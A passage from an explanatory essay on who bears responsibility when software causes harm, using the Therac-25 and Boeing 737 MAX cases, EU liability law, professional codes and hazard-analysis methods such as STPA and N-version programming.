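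Hartzog and colleagues argue for keeping human judgement in law enforcement. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and officers would sometimes be lenient, so enforcing those laws perfectly makes them much harsher. An officer can let off a driver who is rushing someone to hospital, but a program can do so only if its designers anticipated such cases and gave it a way to recognise them. Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep people at another, for example to review each finding of guilt or hear appeals.

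This has drawbacks, which Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge. Officers allowed to be lenient can reserve that leniency for people they like, whereas a program would apply the same tolerance to everyone. Reviewers may also add little, because people tend to accept a computer's answer even when they suspect it has malfunctioned. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and sees only the averaged income will probably approve the shop worker's debt. The reviewer needs the fortnightly payslips, enough time to read them, and the authority to cancel the debt.

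A machine might eventually exercise some of this judgement itself. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay 2023) proposes giving AI systems legal standards instead of trying to list every instruction, and tests whether language models can apply the duty to act in another person's interests. OpenAI's latest model at the time correctly answered 78% of questions drawn from American court opinions, compared with 27% for a model from 2020. These results are old and do not show what current models can do. The study also treated the courts' opinions as the right answers, which is reasonable where courts agree. But two federal circuits apply a different test for undue hardship from the rest of the country, and a model that predicted every judge's decision would still not show which test is fairer to debtors.

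## Which people are responsible when many wrote the system?

Even if only people can be responsible for a program, we still have to decide which people are responsible, and for what. In the case of Robodebt, programmers wrote the code, but officials chose to use income averaging.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over important tasks, fewer people were answering for the resulting harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate the four barriers to accountability she described and apply them to machine learning. All four also arise with hand-written systems.

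- *Many hands.* A lift controller may come from a team of programmers, a manager who set the deadline, a firm that supplied the sensors and an owner who chose the cheaper model. If someone gets hurt, each can point to the others.
- *Bugs.* Developers can shrug off an error by saying that all software has errors.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* A clerk who says "the computer rejected your claim" treats the program as though it had made the decision.
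- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim property rights in their software while avoiding liability for what it does. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that digital companies are used to testing products on consumers without fear of liability, while heavily defending their intellectual property.

Nobody can promise that a large program has no errors. A developer who knows this has a reason to test the program thoroughly and to add protection that works when the software fails. If she did neither, the fact that bugs are inevitable is a reason to hold her responsible rather than excuse her.

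### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. The case is a good test of the view that programmers are responsible, because one person wrote the software and it did not use machine learning.

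The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter, it could kill the patient.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which now showed the right treatment. But the program was still setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds. In simplified form, it was doing this:

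```
1  choose the beam settings for the mode typed so far
2  raise the "setting magnets" flag
3  for each magnet:
4      set the magnet and wait
5      if the flag is up and the operator has changed the
       mode during the wait, stop and start again
6      lower the flag
7  if data entry is complete, go on to the next stage
```

Line 6 lowered the flag after the first magnet, so the program ignored any correction during the rest of the 8 seconds. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several events happens first. AECL's repair included lowering the flag only after the last magnet. Line 7 also needed correcting, because "complete" meant only that the cursor had once reached the bottom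 of the screen, even if the operator had since moved it back up.

The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

The rule that Matthias applies to traditional coders makes the programmer responsible for this error. But the Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same error and did not hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then worked normally for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, discovered that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the fault that had caused the deaths in Tyler. Separate circuits on the Therac-20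 kept the beam off. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections, called interlocks, on the Therac-25, and relied on software instead.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, but it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure. Whoever decided to remove the interlocks therefore had no good evidence that the software could replace them. It isn't clear whether the programmer had any say in that decision. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software. The programmer left in 1986, and lawyers in one case could not get information about him or her from the company.

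AECL also had several chances to find the problem.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Suspected a faulty switch, could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones |
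| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Found a second, unrelated software error |

The staff in Yakima later wrote that they had not suspected their machine in 1985 partly because of the claimed improvement in safety. Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, said AECL told him after the fourth accident that it knew of no other overdoses. Three weeks later the Tyler machine fatally injured another patient. Hager and the operator then worked out that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entries on the screen quickly, and Hager practised until he could reproduce it at will.

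The error behind the last accident was in a counter that could hold numbers only up to 255. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. It added one on each pass through its set-up routine, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, which had about a 0.4% chance if he was equally likely to press it on any pass. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this, but the company had not yet installed them. In November 1985, more than a year before the accident, a Canadian regulator had also asked for an independent check on the turntable.

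Leveson and Turner list several causes rather than blaming any one person: poor follow-up of reports, too much confidence in software, the removal of interlocks, software engineering that was probably substandard, and unrealistic risk estimates. They consider it a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause, because people then fix that cause and leave the others in place. If the software error were the whole explanation, the only remedies would be perfect software, which is impossible, or no software at all.

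This is good advice for preventing accidents, but it does not show that nobody deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of the people involved in such cases could have acted differently. Blame is also not a fixed amount to be divided. If a programmer and a manager could each have prevented a death by doing their job properly, the manager's failure does not halve the programmer's blame. The strongest case for blame may concern AECL's replies to the hospitals, because by March 1986 the company knew about the injury in Hamilton and had received the report from Yakima.

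### Boeing 737 MAX

The Therac-25's programmer made mistakes in the code, but the Boeing 737 MAX's software did what its specification required. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

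Boeing had mounted larger engines on the MAX, further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack, the engines generated extra lift that made it easier to pull the nose up. Safety rules require the opposite, which is that a pilot must pull harder as the aircraft gets closer to a stall. Boeing designed MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Roughly, its rule was:

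```
if   the pilots are flying by hand, and
     the wing flaps are up, and
     the measured angle of attack is too high
then move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down;
     if the pilots correct this and the measured angle is
     still too high 5 seconds later, do it again
```

An earlier version of MCAS worked only at high speed and high g-force, as in a tight turn, and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit on tail movement. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

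In requirements engineering terms, Boeing's domain assumptions were false. The company assumed that if MCAS moved the tail when it should not, the pilots would recognise and counter the problem within about four seconds. According to the September 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond to such a failure and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. The committee also reported that a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the design.

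In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA's training officials did not know that Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds. According to the US Justice Department, the technical pilot learned of the change later that year and did not tell them. Many pilots who flew the MAX before the first crash had therefore never heard of MCAS.

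Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in 2019, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manuals and the bad calibration. They also found that the crew who flew the aircraft the day before had faced the same problem but left important details out of their report, and that the pilots on the last flight had not managed the many alarms effectively.

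Responsibility usually requires knowledge, and here different people had different parts of it. An engineer may know that a function depends on one sensor but not how slowly pilots react, while a test pilot may know about the reactions but not the sensor. This is a weak excuse for the company, which employed them both and decided who had to tell whom. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had kept a change to the system from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

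### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This person is usually the nearest operator, such as a pilot or the supervisor of a self-driving car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the people who made it.

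After the second MAX crash, Boeing's chief executive said pilots had in some cases not completely followed the company's procedures. The Ethiopian crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on. The NTSB found that when Boeing tested how pilots would react, it had not simulated all the alarms that a false reading would set off at once.

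An operator in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In the Tempe crash, the operator of Uber's car was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Her guilt does not excuse the company for relying on one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself.

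The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had a much better excuse. Her screen showed an underdose, the manual did not explain the error, and she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator who has pressed "proceed" hundreds of times without harm has little reason to expect harm the next time.

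Experiments suggest that the public may blame operators too readily. In a 2020 article, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would be too lenient about faults in automated cars. But jurors who hear weeks of evidence may judge differently from people who read a short description of an accident.

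People also sometimes blame the computer itself, as Nissenbaum feared. In a study published in 1995, Batya Friedman interviewed 29 male computer science students. She found that 83% said computers make decisions or have intentions, and six students (21%) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and attitudes may have changed since. But these students were learning to program, so they should have been more aware than most people that someone had written the instructions.

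### Choosing who has to answer

Matthias thinks that some machines create a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over them. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that any such gap would result from human choices, not from the technology's complexity. Researchers, funders, regulators and customers all influence which machines people build. If they accept a machine that nobody can control, they must still decide whether anyone will answer for it. They could hold the manufacturer to account whether or not it controls the machine.

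Johnson focuses mainly on accountability, which she treats as a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation, and the other can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. Laws, job descriptions and professional codes help establish what each party can expect. When many people contribute to a system, each person or firm can be accountable for its own contribution, such as the design, the parts or the instructions. Johnson favours keeping people responsible because it pressures developers to make their products safe.

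Her argument shows that people can always arrange for someone to explain and pay. It is less convincing about blame. A town could agree to punish lift manufacturers for every long wait, but the agreement would not make them deserve it. Matthias objected that such blame would be unjust.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) help answer this question in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing on its own. They note that responsibility gaps can occur with systems that do not learn.

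| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame because of what one intended, knew or controlled | A combination of faults that no engineer could have foreseen injures a lift passenger |
| Moral accountability | Being able to explain one's actions and reasons to other people | A hospital's staff cannot tell a patient what "Malfunction 54" means |
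| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | A benefits system cuts payments and keeps no record of the reasons |
| Active responsibility | Recognising one's duty to prevent harm, and being able and willing to fulfil it | Gotterbarn's programmer never thought about who might be under the X-ray device |

Johnson's argument works well for both kinds of accountability, since institutions can require explanations and records. For culpability, Matthias may be right that some harms are nobody's fault. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the reply that such harms are not new. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that a bridge can collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society accepts this if the builders kept the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has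 settled what reasonable care means for AI. This objection is weaker for hand-written control software. Makers of radiation machines used hardware interlocks before AECL removed them, so there was an established standard for judging the company.

In the Therac-25 and 737 MAX cases, some people had relevant warnings and could have acted on them. The gaps were mostly in accountability and active responsibility. Hospitals could not get clear answers from AECL, and an engineer asked a good question about a sensor, but the design did not become safer. Finding someone to blame afterwards would not have fixed either problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting new legal rules or explainable programs to close all four gaps.

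### Who pays under European law

A court can sometimes order compensation without deciding who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The European Union has had such a rule since 1985, but it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly defines software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

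Suppose the passenger whom the idle-car rule took to the burning lobby is injured and claims compensation under the directive. She would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product.

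The directive also deals with several of Nissenbaum's barriers. If more than one company is liable, the passenger can claim the full amount from any of them, which leaves the companies to argue about their shares. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the passenger shows that the defect or link is likely. AECL refused to show hospitals its source code, and rules like these would make such a refusal riskier.

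Manufacturers have several defences:

- The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. A company cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates under its control.
- Scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence under certain conditions.
- The company made only a component, and the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the main manufacturer's instructions.

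A maintenance firm that substantially modifies a lift outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. An individual programmer is normally not liable, even for code they wrote, because the directive is aimed at businesses and not their employees.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. Matthias's executive, who missed his meeting because of a lift, could not use it to recover his costs. Neither could someone in Europe who was billed for a false debt like those under Robodebt. They would need another legal basis, such as a contract or a claim against the government.

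### Hand-written systems and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies before and after they sell certain AI systems. It applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble says its definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. Software that only applies such rules, like a simple drug-dose checker, therefore falls outside the Act.

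The boundary is less clear for more complicated hand-written programs, because the preamble also counts some systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that searches ahead and rates positions with a hand-written formula, but they include early expert systems that drew medical conclusions from knowledge supplied by specialists. MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI, and Stockfish with its classical evaluation probably would not. The eight-line lift dispatcher looks more like the chess program, since it compares three options using a fixed formula.

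The manufacturer of a fully hand-written system can be liable for injuries even if the system falls outside the AI Act. Other safety laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices, may also apply. The software in the Therac-25 might not have been AI under the Act, but it would have been part of a dangerous product.

The United States has no single equivalent of the European directive, and product liability is mostly governed by state law. *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* (Turner and Richardson, 1999) reported that courts had not yet applied strict product liability to software, although commentators agreed that many software systems were products. Courts have since disagreed about software sold or offered on its own. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. Software built into a machine is less of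 a problem, because the injured person can sue over the machine as a whole.

Many American states also require anyone who claims a design was defective to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so these cases resemble disputes about whether the company took enough care. Patients injured by the Therac-25 could have pointed to the Therac-20 as an alternative, because its circuits kept the beam off when the same software failed. The parties settled the Marietta case and the second Yakima case, so no court decided the point in either.

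## What must designers do when the specification will have gaps?

Designers' duties begin when they write the objective, before any court decides who pays for an injury. Engineers who minimise the mean wait have decided that a few passengers may wait a long time so that the rest wait less. They should be able to justify that choice to the people on floor 8. If they know their specification is incomplete, they should also plan for what it leaves out.

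Designers can meet the second duty because they can predict that there will be gaps without knowing where, even though nobody can plan for a situation they haven't thought of. Spacecraft engineers, for example, kept adding requirements for years after launch. If a combination of faults that no engineer had met injures a passenger, the programmer has a good excuse for not having written a rule about it, but the team has a much weaker excuse if it gave nobody a way to stop the lift.

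### Five rules for people who make and use software

In 2010, an informal group of computing professionals and academics began writing a short statement of who is responsible for software. By 2012, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, set out its five rules, which are roughly as follows:

1. Those who design, develop or deploy software are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with people who knowingly use it.
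2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people join in. Each person must answer for the effects that he or she could reasonably have foreseen.
3. People who knowingly use the software are responsible for how they use it.
4. All of these people must make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system of people, machines and institutions around the software.
5. Those who make, promote or evaluate the software should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or that wider system.

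The fourth rule requires a lift programmer to make a reasonable effort to find out about the building's fire alarm and the people who need to get out. Without this requirement, the second rule would seem to reward ignorance, because a programmer who never thinks about fires cannot foresee that an idle lift car will take someone to a burning lobby.

But neither rule defines "reasonable". Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, apply the rules to automated driving and acknowledge that people disagree about what designers can be expected to foresee. They also distinguish designers, who have a say in higher-level decisions, from coders, who mostly implement them. Holding "the programmers" responsible blurs this difference. The designer of the lift system can ask the owner whether the alarm could send the dispatcher a signal. A coder who receives a one-line instruction to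 send idle cars to the lobby may never speak to the owner, though she can still ask the designer.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, evaluate systems thoroughly and report signs of risk. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, members should reassess it often while it is in use or not deploy it. The revisers replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because they wanted to guide people's judgement rather than give them rigid rules, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

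McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the Code has this effect. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half saw a short version of the Code and a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure".

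Participants who had seen the Code did not differ significantly on any dilemma from those who had not. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met pollution limits only when their software detected an inspection. In response to it, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The study could have missed a moderate effect. On a dilemma about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the Code chose one option, compared with 59% of the others. With groups this small, either chance or a real effect could easily produce that difference. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, after reading the Code once. The result is good evidence that handing developers a code has little effect, but weaker evidence about years of training.

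None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they see how their own choices resemble notorious ones. But students were not randomly assigned to learn about the case, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

### From a value to a requirement

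IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, gives engineers a process to follow instead of a list of principles. They describe how and where people will use the system, ask those affected which values it might help or harm, and rank the answers. They then turn the values into requirements and design the system to meet them, keeping a record that links each requirement to the value behind it. For the lifts, one thread of that record might be:

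```
value          people with disabilities can use the building
               as easily as everyone else
requirement    a wheelchair user can board a car within
               two minutes of calling one
specification  a separate call button; the dispatcher answers it
               only with a car carrying less than 200 kg
test           200 calls from a wheelchair user at busy times
```

If a manager later wanted to remove the weight sensors to save money, she could see from the record whom this would affect. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such note in the source code explaining why three variables were unprotected.

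The record also makes mistakes easier to find, such as using weight as a proxy for floor space when two empty prams weigh little but could leave no room for a wheelchair. The process does not settle disagreements about values. If commuters object to losing a car to the separate button, the organisation still has to rank their convenience against access for wheelchair users. Following the standard shows that it considered both, but not that it ranked them well.

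Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, is an older approach with similar aims. Designers identify the values at stake, study the people affected, and examine how technical choices support or obstruct those values. The people affected include some who never use the system, such as a tenant whose bedroom is next to the lift shaft and who hears an empty car return to the lobby all night because of line 8.

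### Looking for hazards in the dispatcher

Consulting people about values may not reveal how a particular command could hurt someone, so engineers use hazard analysis to look for such dangers before an accident happens. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask of each part of a system what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with a possible accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

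A search for broken parts can easily miss the idle elevator car that goes to a burning lobby, because its motor, doors and program all work. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers such cases. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes the method's purpose as identifying scenarios that lead to hazards, and therefore to losses, so that engineers can eliminate or control them. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas) includes flawed requirements among the causes of accidents that fault trees overlook.

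For the lifts, STPA begins with a list of losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as a passenger's death or injury. The engineers then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a car carrying people to a floor that is on fire.

Next, the engineers draw a diagram of what controls what, and what information comes back. The dispatcher controls the motors and doors and receives button presses and car positions. Nothing in the diagram connects it to the fire alarm, and the engineers may notice this at once. They then consider how each command could be unsafe.

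| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the lifts |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher gives it when it should not | An idle car with a passenger inside goes to a burning lobby |
| The dispatcher does not give it when it should | No car comes for paramedics waiting in the lobby |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A car starts to move before its doors have closed |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The doors stop opening while the gap is too narrow for a wheelchair |

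The engineers turn each unsafe command into a constraint, such as "the dispatcher must never send a car to a floor where there is a fire". Finally, they ask how the system could still break the constraint. The cable from the alarm might break, or a car might already be between floors 2 and 1 when the alarm goes off. To guard against a broken cable, the engineers could also require the dispatcher to treat a lost signal as a fire.

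STPA can find hazards even when nothing breaks, but it relies on the list of losses. If nobody lists "some people can never get into a car", the engineers could analyse every command and still overlook the wheelchair user on floor 6.

### How STPA compares with older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven, who applied the methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use.

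Other comparisons have had mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that a standard aerospace process had left out, particularly ones involving software and people. But Leveson invented STPA, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor recalls that Daniel Jackson reanalysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a tool for checking formal models, and found problems that STPA had missed.

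None of these comparisons counted accidents, and finding more requirements is useful only if the extra ones matter and engineers act on them. The evidence gives a modest reason to use STPA for software and a stronger reason to have a second team repeat the analysis with another method.

### Limits, fallbacks and a second opinion

Since any analysis can miss something, designers also need to limit the damage from what they missed. They can start by declaring an operating domain, the set of conditions under which they claim the system works. For the dispatcher, this could be three working cars, ordinary passenger traffic and nobody moving furniture. The promise that a car will come within two minutes fails if every stop takes much more than 7 seconds, so the program could time the stops and alert the caretaker when they regularly take longer, instead of relying on someone to remember the limit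 from the manual.

When the system leaves its operating domain or detects a fault, it should enter a safe fallback state. Many lifts respond to a fire alarm by going to a designated exit floor, or to an alternative if the fire is on that floor, then opening their doors and staying there. Stopping immediately would be simpler but could trap people between floors in a shaft full of smoke.

The fallback also has to work when the main program does not. One proposal is to have three teams write the program independently and let the system follow the majority. Engineers call this N-version programming. If each program fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about

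3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

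The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But their failures were far from independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that programs that failed independently would have failed together on about 127 inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

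The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these errors. If the specification had omitted something, all 27 programs could have shared the omission, and a vote would not have helped.

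Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other problems, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. So voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but only weakly against mistakes that many programmers make.

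Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures. A better backup works differently from the program it protects. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off even when the same software error occurred as in the Therac-25. Lifts have a mechanical brake that grips the rails if a car descends too fast, regardless of the dispatcher's commands to the motor.

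People can be a backup too, if they have the information and time to act. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (*Technology and Society*, 2017) argues that a drone operator who may have to intervene must be able to follow and understand the aircraft's status continuously. Designers should also consider what an override allows. Anyone in a lift should be able to stop the doors from closing on someone, but only a firefighter with a key should be able to send the lift to a floor where the alarm has gone off. On the Therac-25, one keystroke let an operator continue after an error message she had no way to understand.

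### Arguing that the system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Part of one for the lifts might read:

```
claim       the dispatcher never sends a car to a floor on fire
argument    the alarm reports the floor, and the program then
            refuses every trip there
evidence    a proof about the program; a test of each detector
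assumption  the caretaker tests the detectors every month
weak point  smoke may take a minute to reach a detector
```

A fire officer who knows nothing about programming could read this and question the assumption or ask what happens during that minute. The claim is also precise enough for someone to disprove.

Very small probabilities in a safety case deserve suspicion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, this would take more than 340 years.

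Designers therefore have to keep collecting evidence after release. The mean wait alone would hide the long waits on floor 8, so the lifts should record waits for each floor. They could also count how often someone presses a landing button again just after a car has left. A single repeat press may mean nothing, but repeat presses every morning on floor 6 probably mean the cars are leaving someone behind. The engineers have to plan these records early so that they have the data to study later.

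Designers should also decide before release what would make them withdraw the system and who has the authority to do it. Otherwise, the people who would have to admit a mistake also decide whether there was one. AECL repeatedly assured hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have caused an injury, and the hospitals kept treating patients with it. For the lifts, the owner could give the caretaker the power to return to an older, simpler program after any unexplained incident.

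### People who cannot stop a release

Many developers have no power to stop a release, so it can seem unfair to give them these duties. Richard De George made a similar argument about engineers at Ford, whose Pinto had a fuel tank positioned where it was dangerous in rear-end collisions. According to Borenstein and colleagues, he thought engineers generally should not have to challenge their managers' decisions, because doing so could end their careers. He thought regulators were mainly responsible for correcting such problems.

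Borenstein and colleagues think design engineers share responsibility for safety trials, even under pressure from management. The Ford Pinto met the safety standards of its time, and companies that wait for regulators may not act until people have died.

De George is right that it's unfair to blame a junior coder for failing to stop a release. But the coder can put a warning in writing, ask who will answer it, and refuse to say a test passed when it didn't. If managers ignore a serious risk, under the ACM Code she may have to report it outside the company, though the Code also warns against careless reporting. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the test-evading software but did not tell the authorities. Employers could make this choice easier by giving someone outside each project the power to halt a release. Under the second of the five rules, the coder's warning doesn't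 reduce the manager's responsibility, and it makes it harder for the manager to claim ignorance.

### Paperwork in place of judgement

Safety cases, value records and hazard tables can also become substitutes for thinking. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

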